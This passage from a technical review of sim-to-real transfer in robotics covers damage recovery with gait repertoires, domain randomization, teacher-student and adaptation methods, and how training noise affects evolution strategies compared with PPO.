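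Koos and colleagues tested the approach on a small wheeled robot, the e-puck, which had to navigate, and on a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints, which had to walk. Their baselines included optimization on the real robot, a noise-based method modelled on Jakobi's, and local search. On both robots, the transferability approach took only about ten real experiments to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

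With ten measurements, the surrogate can easily be wrong about behaviour unlike anything the robot has tried. Under the disparity measure, a controller that does better in reality than in simulation counts as a poor transfer, as it did under the standard that Jakobi dropped in 1997. The method can avoid the simulator's errors but not correct them, so it fails if every good controller depends on something the simulator gets wrong.

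### Inferring a simulator of the robot's own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson used trials on a real robot to build the simulator itself. They wanted a robot that could recover from damage without a prepared plan. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover cannot attempt recovery hundreds of thousands of times, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

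Their robot had four legs, eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors. The program started with no information about how the parts fitted together, and worked as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. An optimizer searches for simulated bodies, or self-models, that would have tilted in the same way. It produces 15 candidates.
3. The program searches for the movement on which the 15 candidates disagree most, and the robot performs it.
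4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new recording added. After 16 cycles it takes the most accurate model.
5. Another search finds a gait that carries the modelled robot forward, and the real robot uses that gait.

Trying a movement on the robot helps to separate the candidates only if they predict different results. If half predict a tilt of 10° to the left and half predict a tilt to the right, for example, one trial can count against half of them.

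Bongard and his colleagues ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that used 16 random movements. The chosen movements led to a model with correctly connected limbs in 13 of the 30 runs, and the random versions did so in 7 and 8. That difference could be due to chance, but the mean model error was clearly lower with the chosen movements, at 7.3 cm compared with 9.6 and 9.7 cm.

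They then removed part of one leg. The program kept the connections it had already inferred and adjusted only the sizes of the limbs. With chosen movements, its estimate of the shortened leg's length (actually 9.7 cm) was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for random movements. Gaits optimized in the revised model kept the robot moving forward.

This result took more than the 16 movements of a single run. The team did 30 runs, with 480 movements in total, and generated gaits from the best model of the run whose candidates agreed most. Agreement is a reasonable guide, because it correlated with accuracy and a robot can compute it without outside help. Still, a robot with only one run would more often than not have ended up with a model whose limbs were wrongly connected.

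A self-model also has to be able to represent the damage. Here the search could shorten a leg in the model but could not represent a weak motor or a slippery floor. A gait optimized in a self-model can also exploit the model's errors, as it can with a hand-built simulator. Even before the damage, the real robot did not move exactly as predicted, most likely because of friction and its ability to tip either way from symmetrical postures.

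In 2013, Koos, Cully and Mouret introduced T-Resilience, an algorithm that adapts a robot's gait to damage without diagnosing the fault. Their six-legged robot kept the model of its undamaged body and used the transferability approach to avoid gaits that behaved differently in reality than in the model. A gait that relies on a broken leg has a large disparity, so the search moves to gaits that use the leg less. With 25 tests and about 20 minutes of running time, T-Resilience gave better results than self-modelling on the same robot.

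### Storing thousands of gaits before the damage

Most of the twenty minutes is computing time, because the search starts only after the damage. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) moved the search to before deployment. Its method, Intelligent Trial and Error, first builds a repertoire of different gaits in simulation, so a damaged robot only has to find one that still works.

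The robot had six legs and 18 motors. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set the size, timing and shape of a repeating movement for each leg. The controllers were therefore much simpler than neural networks and did not react to sensors. A camera on the robot measured how far it walked, but only to score the trial.

The designer chooses how to sort the gaits. Cully and colleagues used the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five possible values give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and each cell can hold one gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills them:

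1. Simulate 400 random gaits. Put each one in the cell that matches its leg contacts, and keep only the fastest gait in each cell.
2. Pick a stored gait at random, copy it, and give each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
3. Simulate the copy for five seconds, recording its speed and how long each leg touched the ground.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the gait already there. Return to step 2.

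In MAP-Elites, a gait competes only with gaits in the same cell, which use the legs in the same way. A slow gait that barely uses the left middle leg therefore survives until the search finds a faster one that uses the legs in that way. Researchers call this kind of search quality-diversity. Keeping a variety of gaits also helps the search find fast ones, because a change to a good gait in one cell often produces a good gait for another. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s. Random sampling with the same number of simulations filled about 8,600 cells, with an average of 0.06 m/s.

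The full run used 40 million simulations and took two weeks on a 16-core computer. On a real robot it would have taken 6.3 years of walking.

### Choosing the next gait to test

After damage, the simulated speeds are no longer reliable, but they are still a useful first guess. Cully and colleagues correct them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. In ordinary use, the model would start from the same prediction everywhere. Here it starts from the repertoire's simulated speeds and models only the difference between simulation and reality:

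$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{m})$$

The left side is the new prediction for gait x, and $m(x)$ is its speed in simulation. The vector $\mathbf{r}$ contains the real speeds of the gaits tested so far and $\mathbf{m}$ their simulated speeds, so $\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{m}$ lists the simulator's errors. The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ contains the similarity of x to each tested gait, on a scale from 0 to 1. The matrix $K$ contains the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise, and its inverse prevents two nearly identical trials from counting twice. The prediction for a gait is therefore its simulated speed plus the simulator's errors on the tested gaits, weighted by their similarity to it.

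Suppose the first gait walks at 0.40 m/s in simulation but at 0.10 m/s on the damaged robot, which is 0.30 m/s slower. With the settings for the six-legged robot, a gait that differs only in keeping one leg on the ground for an extra quarter of the time has a similarity of 0.75 to the tested gait. If its simulated speed was 0.38 m/s, its new predicted speed is 0.38 − 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.15 m/s. If the tested gait never put a particular leg down and another gait never lifts it, their similarity is only 0.06, so a prediction of 0.36 m/s for the other gait falls only to 0.34 m/s. The one failed trial has effectively ruled out a family of similar gaits, and the robot next tries a gait from a different family.

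The next gait to test is the one with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty, which is small near tested gaits and large far from them. A high $\kappa$ would send the robot to unexplored parts of the repertoire. Cully and colleagues chose a low value, 0.05, because MAP-Elites had already done most of the exploring.

The robot stops testing when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials. Failed trials lower the predictions and therefore the target, so the search can end even when the damaged robot can no longer reach its original speeds. For the same reason, a robot whose repertoire holds only poor gaits for the new condition will end up with one of them.

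### Results on damaged robots

Cully and colleagues built eight repertoires and ran the search five times with each repertoire in each of six conditions, for 240 runs on the real robot. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two sets of three legs.

| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
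| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Nine in ten runs took between 3 and 16 trials, and between 24 and 134 seconds. The robot recovered between 53% and 75% of its undamaged speed. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

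Even the undamaged robot needed a median of three trials, so the gait that performed best in simulation was usually not good enough on the real robot. The procedure therefore corrects for the reality gap as well as for damage.

When the robot lost its left middle leg, most of the gaits that had looked promising stopped working, but some gaits that had hardly used that leg still worked well. None of the stored gaits had to be robust to damage in general, because the robot could find one that happened to suit the particular fault.

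The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it had no trials in which to adapt. Cully and colleagues ran a more informative comparison in simulation, where they removed each leg in turn and replaced parts of the method. The table gives the median speed of the best gait found.

| Search method | What it searches | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process starting from simulated speeds | Repertoire | 0.26 | 0.31 |
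| Random choice | Repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process without simulated speeds | Repertoire | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient | Repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process without simulated speeds | The 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient | The 36 numbers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A robot that tried 17 stored gaits at random and kept the best reached about 80% of the full method's speed. Most of the recovery therefore came from having good alternatives and testing them. The statistical model made the testing more efficient. The two methods that searched the 36 numbers directly found no working gait in 17 trials, but they started without the results of 40 million simulations, so their failure shows the value of that preparation more than any weakness of the search methods.

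The policy gradient results also do not count against gradient-trained controllers. The policy gradient algorithm estimated a slope by trying small changes to the gait, with 15 trials for each update, and did not backpropagate through a network. It is closer to an evolution strategy than to PPO, which later simulation studies compared directly with repertoires.

### When the repertoire has no answer

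Cully and colleagues also tested a planar robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. Each repertoire stored the arm's postures according to where the gripper ended up. They broke or offset the joints in 14 ways and tested each kind of damage with 15 repertoires. For 12 kinds of damage, the arm came within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run. For the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have worked were not in the repertoire.

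The main limit of the method is that testing cannot produce a working behaviour if none of the stored ones copes with the damage. How behaviours are sorted affects which ones are stored, because MAP-Elites keeps only the best-scoring behaviour in each cell. If arm postures are sorted by the point they reach, two that reach the same point may use the joints very differently, but only one is kept. The choice of measures mattered less for the walking robot, where six drawn at random from a list of 63 gave qualitatively similar results in simulation.

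Unfamiliar ground caused a milder version of the problem. In simulation, repertoires evolved on flat ground still gave damaged robots gaits faster than 0.2 m/s on slopes of up to 10° in either direction. On steeper slopes, they walked more slowly and needed more trials. Cully and colleagues attributed this to the simple controllers, which could not keep the legs vertical on a slope.

The robot has to measure its own performance during the trials, and these measurements can be wrong. When Cully and colleagues' robot flipped over, the camera system sometimes incorrectly recorded that it had travelled several metres, so they had to set such readings to zero. The designer also has to decide how large a drop in performance should start the search.

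### From one skill to moving around

A robot that has to cross a room needs more than a repertoire of ways to walk forward. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier extensions. Reset-free Trial and Error (2018) stores movements that take the robot to many positions. A planner picks the next movement, the robot carries it out, and a Gaussian process compares where the robot ended up with where it should have. The robot adapts on the way to its goal, so nobody has to return it to a starting point between trials. APROL (2020) prepares dozens of repertoires, each for a possible condition such as a broken leg or a slippery floor, and uses the one that best fits what the robot observes.

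Reset-free Trial and Error stores only one way to make each movement. If that way depends on a broken leg, the robot can no longer make that movement. Storing several ways to make each movement would make the repertoire several times larger. Allard and colleagues tried this as a baseline, sorting three-second movements by final position and by which legs touched the ground. MAP-Elites filled about 72,500 of the grid's 640,000 cells, but those movements reached only about 2,530 distinct positions.

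Hierarchical Trial and Error builds movements in three layers. The bottom layer stores one-second movements of a single leg. The middle layer combines six of these to move the whole robot for one second, and the top layer chains three of the combined movements into a three-second movement. The top layer held only about 2,980 movements, each ending at a different position. These movements followed their intended paths more closely than the baseline's did.

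The middle layer contains the alternatives, and it also sorts its movements by which legs spend more than 30% of the time on the ground. Six legs give 64 combinations, although some are impossible, such as walking on no legs. The top layer specifies where each one-second piece should take the robot but not which legs to use. After damage, the planner chooses the destination, and a second Gaussian process predicts which combination of legs will bring the robot closest to it. Each movement the robot makes updates that prediction.

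Allard and colleagues tested the method in a maze, first in simulation with one or two legs disabled and then on a real six-legged robot with a leg removed. In the hardest scenarios, it needed 20% fewer actions than the best alternative in simulation and 43% fewer on the real robot. They also report 78% fewer complete failures. The alternatives included APROL with 21 repertoires that had evolved with one or two legs damaged, while the hierarchical repertoire had evolved only on an intact simulated robot. In this test, having several ways to make each movement helped more than preparing for specific injuries.

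With the hierarchy, the simulated robot could reach the same position near the centre of its range with many combinations of legs. Towards the edge, where it had to walk fastest, fewer combinations worked and the errors were larger. A damaged robot therefore has the fewest alternatives when it has to walk fastest.

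## Randomized simulation for gradient-trained controllers

A damaged robot with a repertoire needs a few trials before it walks well again, but a controller that has to work from its first step must be prepared during training. Gradient-trained controllers are usually prepared with domain randomization, which gives the simulator new random properties for each training trial.

Let λ be the list of properties that vary, such as friction and mass, and let $P_\phi$ be the distribution they come from, where φ stands for the ends of the ranges. Training looks for the weights θ that achieve

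$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P_\phi}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;\Big|\; \pi_\theta,\lambda\right]\right]$$

The inner expectation is the controller's expected return in one simulator, and the outer one averages over simulators. The simplest $P_\phi$ gives each property its own range and makes every value in the range equally likely. PPO needs no changes to optimize this objective, because it uses only the sensor readings, commands and rewards from each trial and never differentiates the simulator.

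The formula does not include the real robot, so transfer depends on whether the robot's properties fall within the randomized ranges, or at least have effects that some simulator within those ranges also produces.

### What coverage costs

Suppose a four-legged robot trains with random floor friction, payload and motor delay. Each is independently favourable with probability $q$. A fast gait scores 10 if the floor grips, the load is light and the delay is short; otherwise the robot falls and scores 0. A cautious gait scores 6 in all conditions. The fast gait's expected score is then $10q^3$.

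| Probability that each property is favourable | Fast gait | Cautious gait | Best gait for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.80 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

With narrow ranges (q = 0.95), training favours the fast gait because its average score is higher, even though it falls in 14% of the simulators. With wider ranges, training favours the cautious gait, so a real robot with good grip, a light load and a short delay will score 6 when it could have scored 10. The last column is for a controller that knows which condition it is in and can switch gaits.

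Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) measured this drawback in *RMA*, using a full physics simulation of the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. They randomized friction coefficients between 0.05 and 4.5, payloads up to 6 kg and motor strengths between 90% and 110%, but did not vary motor delay. In tests with slightly wider ranges, controllers with no information about these properties succeeded in 62.4% of trials, compared with 76.2% for controllers that received information computed from the true values.

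### Ranges that widen as the controller succeeds

Setting the ranges by hand takes many rounds of testing on the robot. In 2019, OpenAI automated this for a robot hand that first turned a block to target orientations and then manipulated a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes the method, automatic domain randomization:

1. Each range starts as a single value. For the hand's physics, this value comes from calibration against the real robot.
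2. In an ordinary trial, the program draws every property from its current range, and PPO learns from the result.
3. In some trials, the program picks one property and fixes it at the upper or lower end of its range. It records how many goals the controller reaches.
4. When it has enough results for that end, it averages them. A high average moves the end outwards by a fixed step, and a low average moves it inwards.

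If the hand copes with the most slippery cube so far, for example, the program adds cubes that are slightly more slippery. OpenAI measured the overall width of the ranges as the average logarithm of the individual widths:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

where d is the number of properties and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the ends of range i. An increase of 0.69 means that the typical range has doubled in width.

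The team tested controllers on the block by counting how many targets they reached in a row, up to 50. Each controller had 500 simulated trials, all with the manually set ranges, and 10 trials on the real hand.

| How the ranges were set | Width measure | Mean goals in simulation | Mean goals on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 14 days of training | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
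| Automatically, 4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, 14 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, larger run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatically, largest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day controllers had the same network, optimizer and computing power, and differed only in their training ranges. One controller's ranges were set automatically and were typically at least 1.6 times as wide as the other's. That controller reached 10.6 more goals on the real hand, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, although it scored lower in the simulated test. With only one controller of each kind, part of the difference on the real hand could come from a lucky training run.

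Gradually widening the randomization ranges also makes learning faster. OpenAI trained controllers from scratch with ranges fixed at the widths that the automatic method had reached. In simulated tests, these controllers improved more slowly than one trained with growing ranges, and those with the widest ranges improved slowest.

The Rubik's Cube test had 43 goals in sequence, 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best controller averaged 26.8 goals over ten trials, getting at least halfway in six and finishing in two. A controller trained with hand-set randomization ranges averaged 1.8. The best results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the same controller averaged 12.8 goals and never finished.

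### Memory as a way to identify the simulator

The hand's network had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. Because the simulated physics stayed the same within a trial, the network could use the cube's earlier movements to predict how the cube would respond. OpenAI thought that very wide randomization ranges would encourage this, since a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulator.

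In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4 seconds. When the team erased the network's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer, and the times then fell again. This increase was much smaller than the initial delay, because the cube's random starting position also slowed the first flip. Only part of the 1.6-second improvement therefore comes from learning about the physics.

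The team also disabled a random joint mid-trial. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell without any search through stored behaviours, but hands with a broken joint never performed as well as intact ones.

### Teachers, students and estimates of hidden properties

Researchers can also show a network directly how to behave when some properties are hidden. A simulator has exact values for friction, terrain and contact forces that a real robot cannot measure. Researchers call these values privileged information. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this information to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walked without cameras.

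They had already modelled the motors realistically and randomized the physics, but found this was not enough for rough ground. Reinforcement learning with only the real robot's sensors also failed to produce walking in a reasonable time. They therefore trained a teacher with exact information about the terrain and the feet's contact with it. The teacher guided the training of a student that received only a history of readings from the joints and an inertial sensor. Throughout training, a program adjusted the terrain to keep it moderately difficult.

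The student controller controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions in a DARPA underground robotics competition without a failure. It walked at 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, compared with about 0.20 m/s for a conventional controller on both surfaces. With a 10 kg load, which the simulator had never included, it climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the conventional controller climbed none.

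Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the student with a network that estimates the hidden conditions. In the first stage, an encoder μ compresses 17 properties of the simulator, e, into eight numbers, z. The controller π chooses each command from the robot's state x, the previous command and z:

$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t)$$

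PPO trains both networks together. The real robot has no access to e, so the second stage trains an estimator to predict z from the last half second of states and commands, minimizing the squared error $\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2$, where $\hat z_t$ is the estimate. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data by letting the simulated robot walk using the estimates, including the bad early ones, because data from only smooth walking with the correct z would not include the stumbles that the estimator's mistakes cause.

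The table shows results from their simulated tests, in which the physical properties also changed at random during a trial.

| Information about the physics | Success | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| None (randomization only) | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates of the properties themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the estimator off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
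| Correct z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

Estimating the compressed numbers (z) recovered most of the benefit of knowing the physics. Estimating the properties themselves led to fewer successes than giving the controller no information. This may be because some combinations of properties affect the robot's movements in the same way, so an estimator can't use the movements to distinguish them, and the controller doesn't need it to. Kumar and colleagues also tested a method that searched for a suitable z using 40,000 samples from the test environment. It succeeded in only 41.7% of trials because the conditions changed faster than it could adapt.

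On the real A1, the weights stayed fixed and only the estimate changed. The robot walked on sand and mud and through tall vegetation without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials down trail stairs, 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, and 90% on an oily surface. It also carried 12 kg, twice the maximum payload in training, with a high success rate. When the team switched the estimator off, the robot stopped making progress when carrying more than 8 kg, though it rarely fell. The indoor tests, including those with payloads, had only five trials per condition.

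*CTS* (2024) trains the teacher and student at the same time. The method worked on two-legged robots and on four-legged robots of different sizes, which crossed stairs and moving platforms.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

Racing drones fly so close to their physical limits that caution is expensive. For them it makes sense to correct the simulator first and then randomize what remains uncertain. One way is to record real flights and train a second model, g, to predict the simulator's errors. The corrected simulator predicts

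$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+g(s_t,a_t)$$

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a version of this for fast drones, in which a neural network adds missing forces and torques to an aerodynamic model. These corrections, like the sensor recordings that Miglino and colleagues used in 1995, are most reliable in conditions similar to those in the data.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, combined training in simulation with data from the physical world. Their drone, Swift, navigated using only its onboard sensors. It won several races against each of three human champions, two of them world champions of international leagues. This is strong evidence that a gradient-trained controller can transfer to reality, but the races don't show how much the real data contributed.

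*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, October 2025) presents a drone controller that maps simplified camera images directly to motor commands. It learns a model of its environment that is also trained to predict privileged information. In real flights, the drone reached 21 m/s and accelerations of 6 g. As the battery drained, the controller estimated the highest speed the motors could still reach and adjusted the flight path accordingly.

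### Common practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, domain randomization was one part of a longer procedure. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend making the simulator as accurate as possible before training the controller to tolerate the remaining errors. Engineers can measure physical properties and delays, match the simulator's control software to the real robot's, or choose sensors that are easier to simulate. Depth images, for example, usually transfer better than colour images. Rewards often penalize large or abrupt commands. Some teams training robot arms to use cameras also mix real recordings with simulated data.

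Much of this also applies to humanoid robots. The survey describes a humanoid whose walking controller learned partly by copying a teacher with privileged information and partly by reinforcement learning, because the teacher and student had different inputs. Other work on humanoids built smooth movement into the training loss, an approach that had worked better than reward penalties on drones. Simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors have made such training much faster. The survey leaves open whether simulation will remain a major tool for developing robots.

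### Whether an estimated context improves transfer

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang et al., 2025) compared controllers trained with plain randomization to controllers that also received an estimate of the hidden physics, called the context. A robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The context represented the box's mass and its friction with the table and with the pushing tool. In a harder version, the box's centre of mass also varied.

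The context estimator was trained to predict the true physical values, to help another network predict the next state, or to improve the controller's own training objective. All controllers were trained with soft actor-critic, a gradient method that reuses stored data from earlier trials. Each method had three controllers, and each controller had 60 trials on the real arm.

| Information given to the controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | With varied centre of mass: simulation | With varied centre of mass: real arm |
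|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Context trained on the true values | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Context trained to predict the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Context trained through the controller's objective | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

Context trained to predict the next state improved real-world success by 9 points in the easier task and 16 points in the harder one. It improved success in simulation by 6 and 10 points, so most of the real-world gain came from a better controller and the rest from a smaller drop from simulation to reality.

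According to the study's abstract, context improved performance in every setting, but the results do not support this. When the centre of mass varied, controllers given the other two kinds of context had lower average returns on the real arm than controllers given no context. One of the three controllers trained through its own objective had failed to learn the task even in simulation, which lowered that group's average. Iannotta and colleagues also varied at most four physical properties and did not compare their estimators with recurrent controllers.

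More accurate estimates could still improve performance considerably. In simulation, a controller given the true values succeeded in 95% of trials with a varied centre of mass, compared with 78% with the best context and 68% with no context.

### The same logic as Jakobi's

Like Jakobi's envelope of noise, domain randomization is based on the idea that a controller cannot rely on a cue that changes from one simulator to the next. OpenAI's camera system for the Rubik's Cube is a clear example. OpenAI trained one network on simulated images with random lighting, materials and camera positions, and another on images without this variation.

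| Training images | Orientation error in simulation | Orientation error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Not randomized | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° |

Two random orientations differ by 126.5° on average, so the first network's estimates on real images were no better than guesses. It had learned to rely on details that existed only in the simulated images.

Jakobi's simulations were deliberately crude, whereas domain randomization usually starts with a detailed simulator and varies its physical properties within plausible ranges. The difference can be small. For example, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal only on rigid ground, and it walked through mud, snow and running water. Automatic domain randomization addresses Jakobi's concern about excessive variation by testing the controller at the ends of the ranges before widening them.

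OpenAI disturbed the simulation with the output of randomly generated neural networks to try to cover errors that nobody had thought to vary. This adds variety, but the disturbances may still not resemble the physics that the simulation leaves out.

### How much gradient descent contributes

The experiments on the robot hand, the A1 and the pushing arm used gradient training throughout and varied either the training ranges or the information about the physics, so gradient descent alone cannot explain the gains.

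Simulator quality matters too. An earlier OpenAI controller averaged 18.8 goals with the block after the team spent months manually tuning the simulation and its random ranges. When the team reran the same controller in 2019, after changes to the hardware, it averaged 4.0. A new controller trained with the old ranges reached only 2.7. The earlier success therefore depended on the simulation closely matching one particular setup, and randomization alone did not preserve that success when the hardware changed.

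The effect of computing power is harder to isolate. OpenAI's largest block run reached 32.0 goals, compared with 13.3 for the 14-day run, but it had both wider ranges and more training. The Rubik's Cube controller trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, gathering about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The A1 needed about 27 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor, so not every task requires OpenAI's scale.

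The reward and training terrain also helped the A1 transfer to reality. Without its estimator, the robot still walked on a wooden floor with no calibration of the simulator. Kumar and colleagues credit training on uneven ground and a reward that discouraged wasted energy and hard footfalls for the robot's transfer to simple surfaces.

Evolution could use many of the same tools. Automatic domain randomization needs only the controller's scores, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes it as independent of the training algorithm. Backpropagation has a clearer advantage when a network learns from known answers, as the A1's estimator and the hand's camera system do, because each example shows how every output should change, whereas an evolution strategy would reduce all the errors to one score. This helps explain why gradient methods can train these networks efficiently. It does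 not show whether the resulting controllers transfer better than evolved ones with the same design and training conditions, and none of these experiments included such an evolved controller.

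## How variation in training conditions affects each method

Evolved and gradient-trained controllers can both train in randomized simulators, and both need that variation to cope with varied conditions later. But variation also makes scores noisy, because a trial's score depends partly on the conditions the simulator happened to draw. A poor controller on a grippy floor can outscore a good one on a slippery floor. PPO automatically corrects for some of this luck, but a basic evolution strategy does not.

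### How luck hides a real difference

Suppose the average scores of two candidates differ by 1 point, and the draw of conditions adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each trial. If each candidate gets its own random conditions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx 14.1$$

With one trial each, the better candidate then scores higher only about 53% of the time. Averaging over n pairs of trials divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 200 pairs, and that error is still as large as the difference between the candidates.

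If the same conditions apply to both candidates and add the same amount to both scores, the noise cancels and one pair of trials is enough. Real conditions rarely affect two controllers equally, so some noise usually remains. If the noise in the two scores has correlation $r$, the standard deviation of the difference is $14.1\sqrt{1-r}$. At $r = 0.9$ this is about 4.5, and 20 pairs give the same precision as 200 pairs with independent conditions.

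An evolution strategy doesn't have to rank every pair of candidates correctly, because it combines many perturbations over many updates. But if the noise is much larger than the differences between candidates, each update is mostly random.

### How PPO's advantage removes some of the luck

PPO's value function predicts less reward in difficult conditions than in easy ones. PPO subtracts that prediction when it computes the advantage, which removes much of the effect of the conditions.

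A volleyball player might lose 3 points on average when the ball comes straight at it and gain 1 point on average when the ball goes to its opponent. If it loses only 2 points in a trial where the ball comes at it, the advantage is about +1, and PPO makes the commands in that trial more likely. If it scores 0 in a trial where the ball goes to its opponent, the advantage is about −1, and PPO makes those commands less likely. An evolution strategy that tested a different candidate in each trial would favour the candidate that scored 0, although the candidate that lost 2 points had played better for its situation.

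The correction depends on how well the value function predicts the outcome of a trial. It can account for a fast ball if the ball's speed is in its input, but not for low friction that the sensors have not yet detected or for a gust of wind later in the trial. Milano and Nolfi suggest giving the value function extra information from the simulator. The controller can still run on a real robot, because it does not need the value function after training.

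Milano and Nolfi also argue that OpenAI-ES should have the advantage when rewards are hard to predict. In their preprint, they wrote that it "might" outperform PPO on such problems. They dropped the "might" in the journal version, but neither version includes an experiment that varies how predictable the reward is.

### The Slime Volley experiments

Milano and Nolfi tested the two methods in Slime Volley, a simulated game in which two players try to land a ball on each other's side of a net. They trained the left player against a fixed opponent. The simulator launched the ball with a random direction and speed. Early in training, when the player could hardly reach the ball, the launch affected the score more than skill did.

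PPO quickly learned to play well, while OpenAI-ES failed. Milano and Nolfi ran ten replications of each method and show 90% confidence intervals on the learning curves, but they report no significance test for this comparison.

They then made every second episode repeat the previous launch at the same speed but in the opposite direction, so both players received equally difficult balls. The range of launches stayed the same, but scores depended less on luck, and OpenAI-ES now learned the game.

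A third experiment changed how OpenAI-ES tests its mirrored pairs of candidates. If a score is the sum of a candidate's skill f and an effect of the conditions c, the difference within a pair is

$$F^+-F^-=\big[f(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-f(\theta-\sigma\epsilon)\big]+(c^+-c^-)$$

In the standard version, the two candidates face different random conditions, so the last bracket adds noise. Milano and Nolfi gave both candidates the same conditions, which makes that bracket zero, and drew new conditions for each pair. This "super-symmetrical" version performed significantly better than standard OpenAI-ES (ten replications, Wilcoxon test, p < 0.01). They report this result only for the game with mirrored launches, so it does not show whether shared conditions would have corrected OpenAI-ES's poor performance in the original game.

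PPO and OpenAI-ES were not compared under closely matched conditions. According to the preprint's appendix, PPO trained a network with 256 internal neurons and OpenAI-ES one with 64. OpenAI-ES evaluated each candidate on only one episode, and Milano and Nolfi do not report whether more episodes would have helped. The appendix also does not make clear how the mirrored launches worked, since with one episode per evaluation, the two launches of a pair may have gone to different candidates. The evidence that noise caused the failure is stronger, because the same evolution strategy succeeded once the launches depended less on luck.

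These experiments measure how well each method learns under variation. They don't measure performance in unseen conditions, since Milano and Nolfi did not train both methods to the same level and then change the ball, the opponent or the physics. PPO's success therefore shows that it can learn from more varied conditions without special measures, but not that its controllers generalize better.

### Evolving controllers for varied conditions

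Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019), in *Robust optimization through neuroevolution*, combined several such measures into one method:

1. Test each candidate in a limited number of random conditions and average the scores.
2. Use the same conditions for every candidate in a generation.
3. Draw new conditions every generation or every few generations.
4. Retest the best candidate of each generation in a separate, fixed set of conditions, and keep the one with the highest retest score.

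The last step guards against choosing candidates that scored highly because they happened to be tested in favourable conditions. For the same reason, an algorithm that keeps parents from one generation to the next has to retest them, as Jakobi's T-maze algorithm did.

The main task was to balance two poles on a moving cart from random starting positions and speeds. The second pole was half as long as the first, which made the task much harder than the standard version, where it is a tenth as long. The score was the fraction of 1,000 time steps completed before a pole tilted too far or the cart left its track.

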